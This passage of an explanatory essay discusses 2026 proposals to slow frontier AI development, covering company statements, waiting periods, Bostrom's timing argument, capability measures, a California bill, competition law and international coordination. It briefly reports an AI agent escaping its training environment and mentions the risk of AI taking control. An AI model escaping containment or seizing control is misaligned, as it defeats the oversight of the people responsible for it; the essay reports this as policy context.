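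The model also concerns spreading change over time. A two-year pause followed by change at the old speed would postpone the benefits without reducing the disruption, unless people used the two years to prepare.

### What the 2026 proposals want time for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of leading AI companies, has 1,386 signatories by the latest count. They asked for an international effort, with US support, to build the tools for a slowdown, but not for an immediate slowdown. Their companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than anyone can understand or control. The signatories wanted time to address new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight, which is mostly safety work. Some added personal comments about adjustment. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that AI may progress "far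 more quickly than societies and states can adapt".

OpenAI's chief scientist went further in September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer (Pachocki, 2026). He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also worries about concentrated power, and about how to preserve human agency and the value of being human when AI can do most tasks. But he ties the speed of development to confidence in safety, and doesn't propose waiting for progress on these other problems.

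Anthropic's chief executive published a plan the same month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

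Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He argues that now even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He writes much less about public deliberation, but says that society must have a say in how people use AI and that pacing AI progress would allow more time for that debate.

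*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pace the most advanced development. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version. It has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly to secure the model and improve its alignment.

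Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal later that day. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want companies to agree how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which would take much public deliberation. Altman also said the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow", as quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). If those capabilities include knowing how to work with AI and govern it, this is the only one of the four proposals in which successful adjustment would itself permit faster progress.

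Safety research and social adjustment can take different amounts of time. A slowdown designed for one also gives time for the other, but it may end too soon. If alignment researchers succeeded after 18 months, most of these proposals would let companies speed up again, even if courts still had no good way to detect faked evidence. Society could also adjust well to existing AI before researchers found a safe way to build anything stronger.

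### People who cannot wait

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he accepts that some people may die because of the delay he is asking for.

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most thorough case against long delays. It considers only the interests of people alive today, so Bostrom doesn't offer it as a complete answer. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without radically better medicine.

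In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 years. Developing it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years.

This makes *B* enormous, but it doesn't show that people should hurry, because the calculation compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. Someone deciding whether to wait a year can usually still have it afterwards. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so on Bostrom's assumptions a year's delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it raises their chance of surviving superintelligence by more than roughly 0.75%. If the risk of catastrophe were 10%, safety researchers would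 have to cut it to about 9.3%. Amodei expects an extra year to reduce the risk by far more than that. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pause briefly before full use. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

A delay meant only to ease adjustment looks much worse by this reasoning. More than 60 million people die each year, and a smoother job market would not justify losing even a modest share of those lives. But this depends on superintelligence saving people soon after it arrives. If hospitals and regulators already have more promising drugs than they can test, a stronger model would speed up few cures, and delaying it would cause few deaths. Bostrom's argument is also about superintelligence, so it is a weaker objection to delaying a model that is only better at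 tasks like bookkeeping.

A slowdown can also spare the uses of AI that people want most. Amodei's waiting period restricts what a new model does inside the company, so medical researchers could still use it from the first day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, wants developers to make AI better at medical research and worse at improving itself. He thinks competition pushes them to do the opposite.

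Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI would improve if nobody slowed it down. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that opponents of the employees' statement want AI to go "fast", but the speed they imagine is "not all that fast" compared with what the statement's supporters expect. Two people might both be happy for AI to transform the economy over ten years. The one who expects that pace anyway will see a slowdown as a pure loss, while the one who expects the transformation to take two years will see a slowdown as the only way to get ten.

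### Whether fourteen days is a slowdown

Some critics think the companies are offering far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day waits would gain 84 days in total. He assumes that there are six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that nothing improves during each wait. Both assumptions are generous to Anthropic, because there may be fewer generations left and its staff can continue research with older models while they wait. He would rather the company stopped altogether, whatever its rivals did.

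The numbers support his complaint. If AI's task length kept growing 180-fold every two years, it would grow by about 10% in 14 days and about 35% in six weeks. Investors don't seem to have expected much lost revenue either. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

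Amodei wants the law to require a longer waiting period, 60 to 90 days for each generation. Over Häggström's six generations, this would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks alignment needs. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer period unless its competitors have to as well. Amodei calls the 14-day version a first small step and an experiment. He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

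The voluntary measures are almost useless for adjustment. Eighty-four days is about one school term, which might be enough for a district to finish a small trial of an AI tutor, but a student halfway through a translation degree needs years. Even 18 months is less time than many governments take to design and pass a retraining law.

### Slowing down in a race

A company that slows down alone can gain the world no more time than its lead over its rivals. If it is three months ahead and stops for a year, a rival catches up after three months, so the world gains only three months. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he calls a six-week delay "very substantial". A company in second place gains the world no time by slowing down, unless the leader follows its example.

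Other companies sometimes follow such examples. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. It works best for practices that cost little, such as publishing a risk report, and less well for those that mean losing a year's sales.

OpenAI is working to automate AI research because Pachocki considers this "the only way to remain at the frontier", though he doubts that researchers collectively should greatly speed up AI research. On the day he published his essay, OpenAI reported that its research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day they worked themselves (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models that month, "at a real competitive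 cost", after an agent escaped its training environment.

The usual argument for a common rule is that if every company would accept a slower race but none can slow down alone without falling behind, a rule that binds them all gives each what it wants. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose such restraint. In Das's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (2026), Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, doubts they will get it, citing business pressure, distrust between countries and the likelihood that China would carry on.

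Others doubt that the companies mean it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points out in the Axios report that technology companies often call for one policy in public while their lobbyists work for the opposite, and that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before its first call for a slowdown, in June. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) adds that a pause would be convenient for a company that already earns billions, since the revenue would continue. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace.

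These suspicions are reasonable, and they matter for how to write a limit as well as whether to have one. A limit on the *rate* of improvement keeps companies in their current order, while a ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets others catch up. So people have more reason to suspect a leading company's motives if it supports only limits on the rate.

The same distinction matters between countries. A Chinese commentary that 虎嗅网 republished in September calls the slowdown an "asymmetric brake", arguing that a country that slows down while behind will never catch up. It describes international coordination, outside audits and compulsory standards as ways to use law to preserve America's lead, and advises China to keep its own pace while building its skill in safety. This is one commentator's view rather than official policy, but Amodei's plan gives it some support, because he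 wants the US to seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. A shared ceiling might be easier for China to accept, but harder for the US.

American supporters of pacing reply that China is a reason to be careful about how to slow down, but not a reason to race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. The size of that lead also limits how much time the US could gain by slowing down alone. If Chinese developers are eight months behind and keep going, the US would gain at most about eight months, though it could gain more if the Chinese models depend on copying American ones.

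Pachocki thinks the best argument for training stronger models quickly is that companies and governments will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend their networks against other people's AI. This argument weakens the case for a general halt, but he adds that it mustn't become an excuse for recklessness.

### What to measure, and who would check

Any limit on AI progress requires a way to measure it. OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, or pieces of words. If it typically gives the correct one a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A perfect predictor would score 1.

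Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, because that can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity.

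The measure also works poorly for a limit set relative to human performance. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that even small, early language models beat people at guessing the next piece of text. By that standard, AI passed people years ago, when it could hardly do anybody's job. A more useful measure for managing adjustment would be how much of a bookkeeper's or translator's work a model can complete without help.

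Governments could instead limit what goes into AI research. In December 2026 Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a California bill that would do this from April 2027. The bill would cap the share of computing power that developers may use for research into advanced AI if they spend more than $1 billion a year on it (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). For a period after finishing a model, a developer could sell it, test it and use it for safety and security, but couldn't use it to automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it could meaningfully slow AI progress.

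Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence because it depends on chips in large buildings, but it is harder to see what the chips are doing. Inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary customer service, and safety research from research that makes AI more capable. Pachocki says that progress in alignment has usually been closely intertwined with general progress. For example, training models on human feedback made them better behaved and was also key to making useful assistants. An exemption for safety work could therefore allow much other research.

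Embedded evaluators might notice this, since they could read internal plans and talk to staff. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would need protection from the company that hosts them, and a rule about what happens when they find a violation. Altman and Brockman's proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it or the penalty for breaking it. Checking is harder still between countries, because a government that fears an enemy's AI also has reason to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres.

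Competition law is another obstacle. It generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell, because such agreements usually raise prices. An agreement to delay better AI could look very similar. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four ways in which developers might pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
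- The developers agree with one another to pause.
- They all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails.
- The law requires them to run the tests and pause.

The second and third carry the greatest legal risk because they rest on an agreement between competitors. The first avoids an agreement but leaves each company exposed to its rivals. Legislation, or an explicit exemption from competition law, is therefore the most dependable route. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. This difficulty is partly useful because officials would have to confirm that a slowdown served the public before companies could use it to protect their profits.

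### What governments are willing to do

American officials have sent mixed signals. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. Yet Amodei reports that the White House has set up a hotline with China for AI incidents, and that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's account of the meeting said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

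Both governments can support human control without slowing AI progress, so these statements are far from a pacing agreement. A hotline could still be a first step, because governments that report accidents to each other learn something about each other's honesty before they have to rely on it for larger commitments.

Congress may become more willing to act in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, as Parekh reports. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation might be a good first step before an international agreement. It would give American regulators practice at checking compliance, though a purely domestic rule could gain no more time than the American lead over other countries.

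Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. None of these would limit the pace of AI development, but a pacing agreement would need disclosure and independent checks before anyone could trust it, and countries that reject a slowdown might still accept those two measures. The G20 also includes countries with no leading AI company, whose people would have to adjust to AI without any control over its pace.

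### Whether anyone would use the time

Extra time helps society adjust to AI only if people use it, and schools' slow response to ChatGPT is not encouraging. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Slower AI progress would give these institutions more time, but they would still have to notice the problems and decide to act. Amodei's five principles for legislation don't cover jobs, schools or courts, so Congress could enact all of them without addressing the problems there.

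A slowdown could even reduce the pressure to act. Legislators who hear that AI companies have agreed to slow down may turn to other issues, especially if unemployment is still low.

Some adjustment happens without legislation. If AI took over most bookkeeping and 3% of bookkeepers retired each year, about 6% would retire during a two-year change and about 15% during a five-year one. Others could save money, finish a degree or move to another part of the firm, and students would stop choosing the occupation. They could all prepare much better if they knew when the work would change, which they can't learn from a company's unannounced six-week delay.

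A government that wanted time for adjustment would therefore have to specify what must be done in that time. A law that imposed a waiting period could also set dates by which unemployment insurance must cover people whose whole occupation is shrinking, or by which courts must have new rules for recorded evidence. Forbidding stronger models until those tasks were finished would be risky, because opponents of AI could then block the models by delaying the reforms, and much of the harm would fall on patients. With fixed dates, officials who did nothing would miss their deadline in public, and the slowdown would still end on time.
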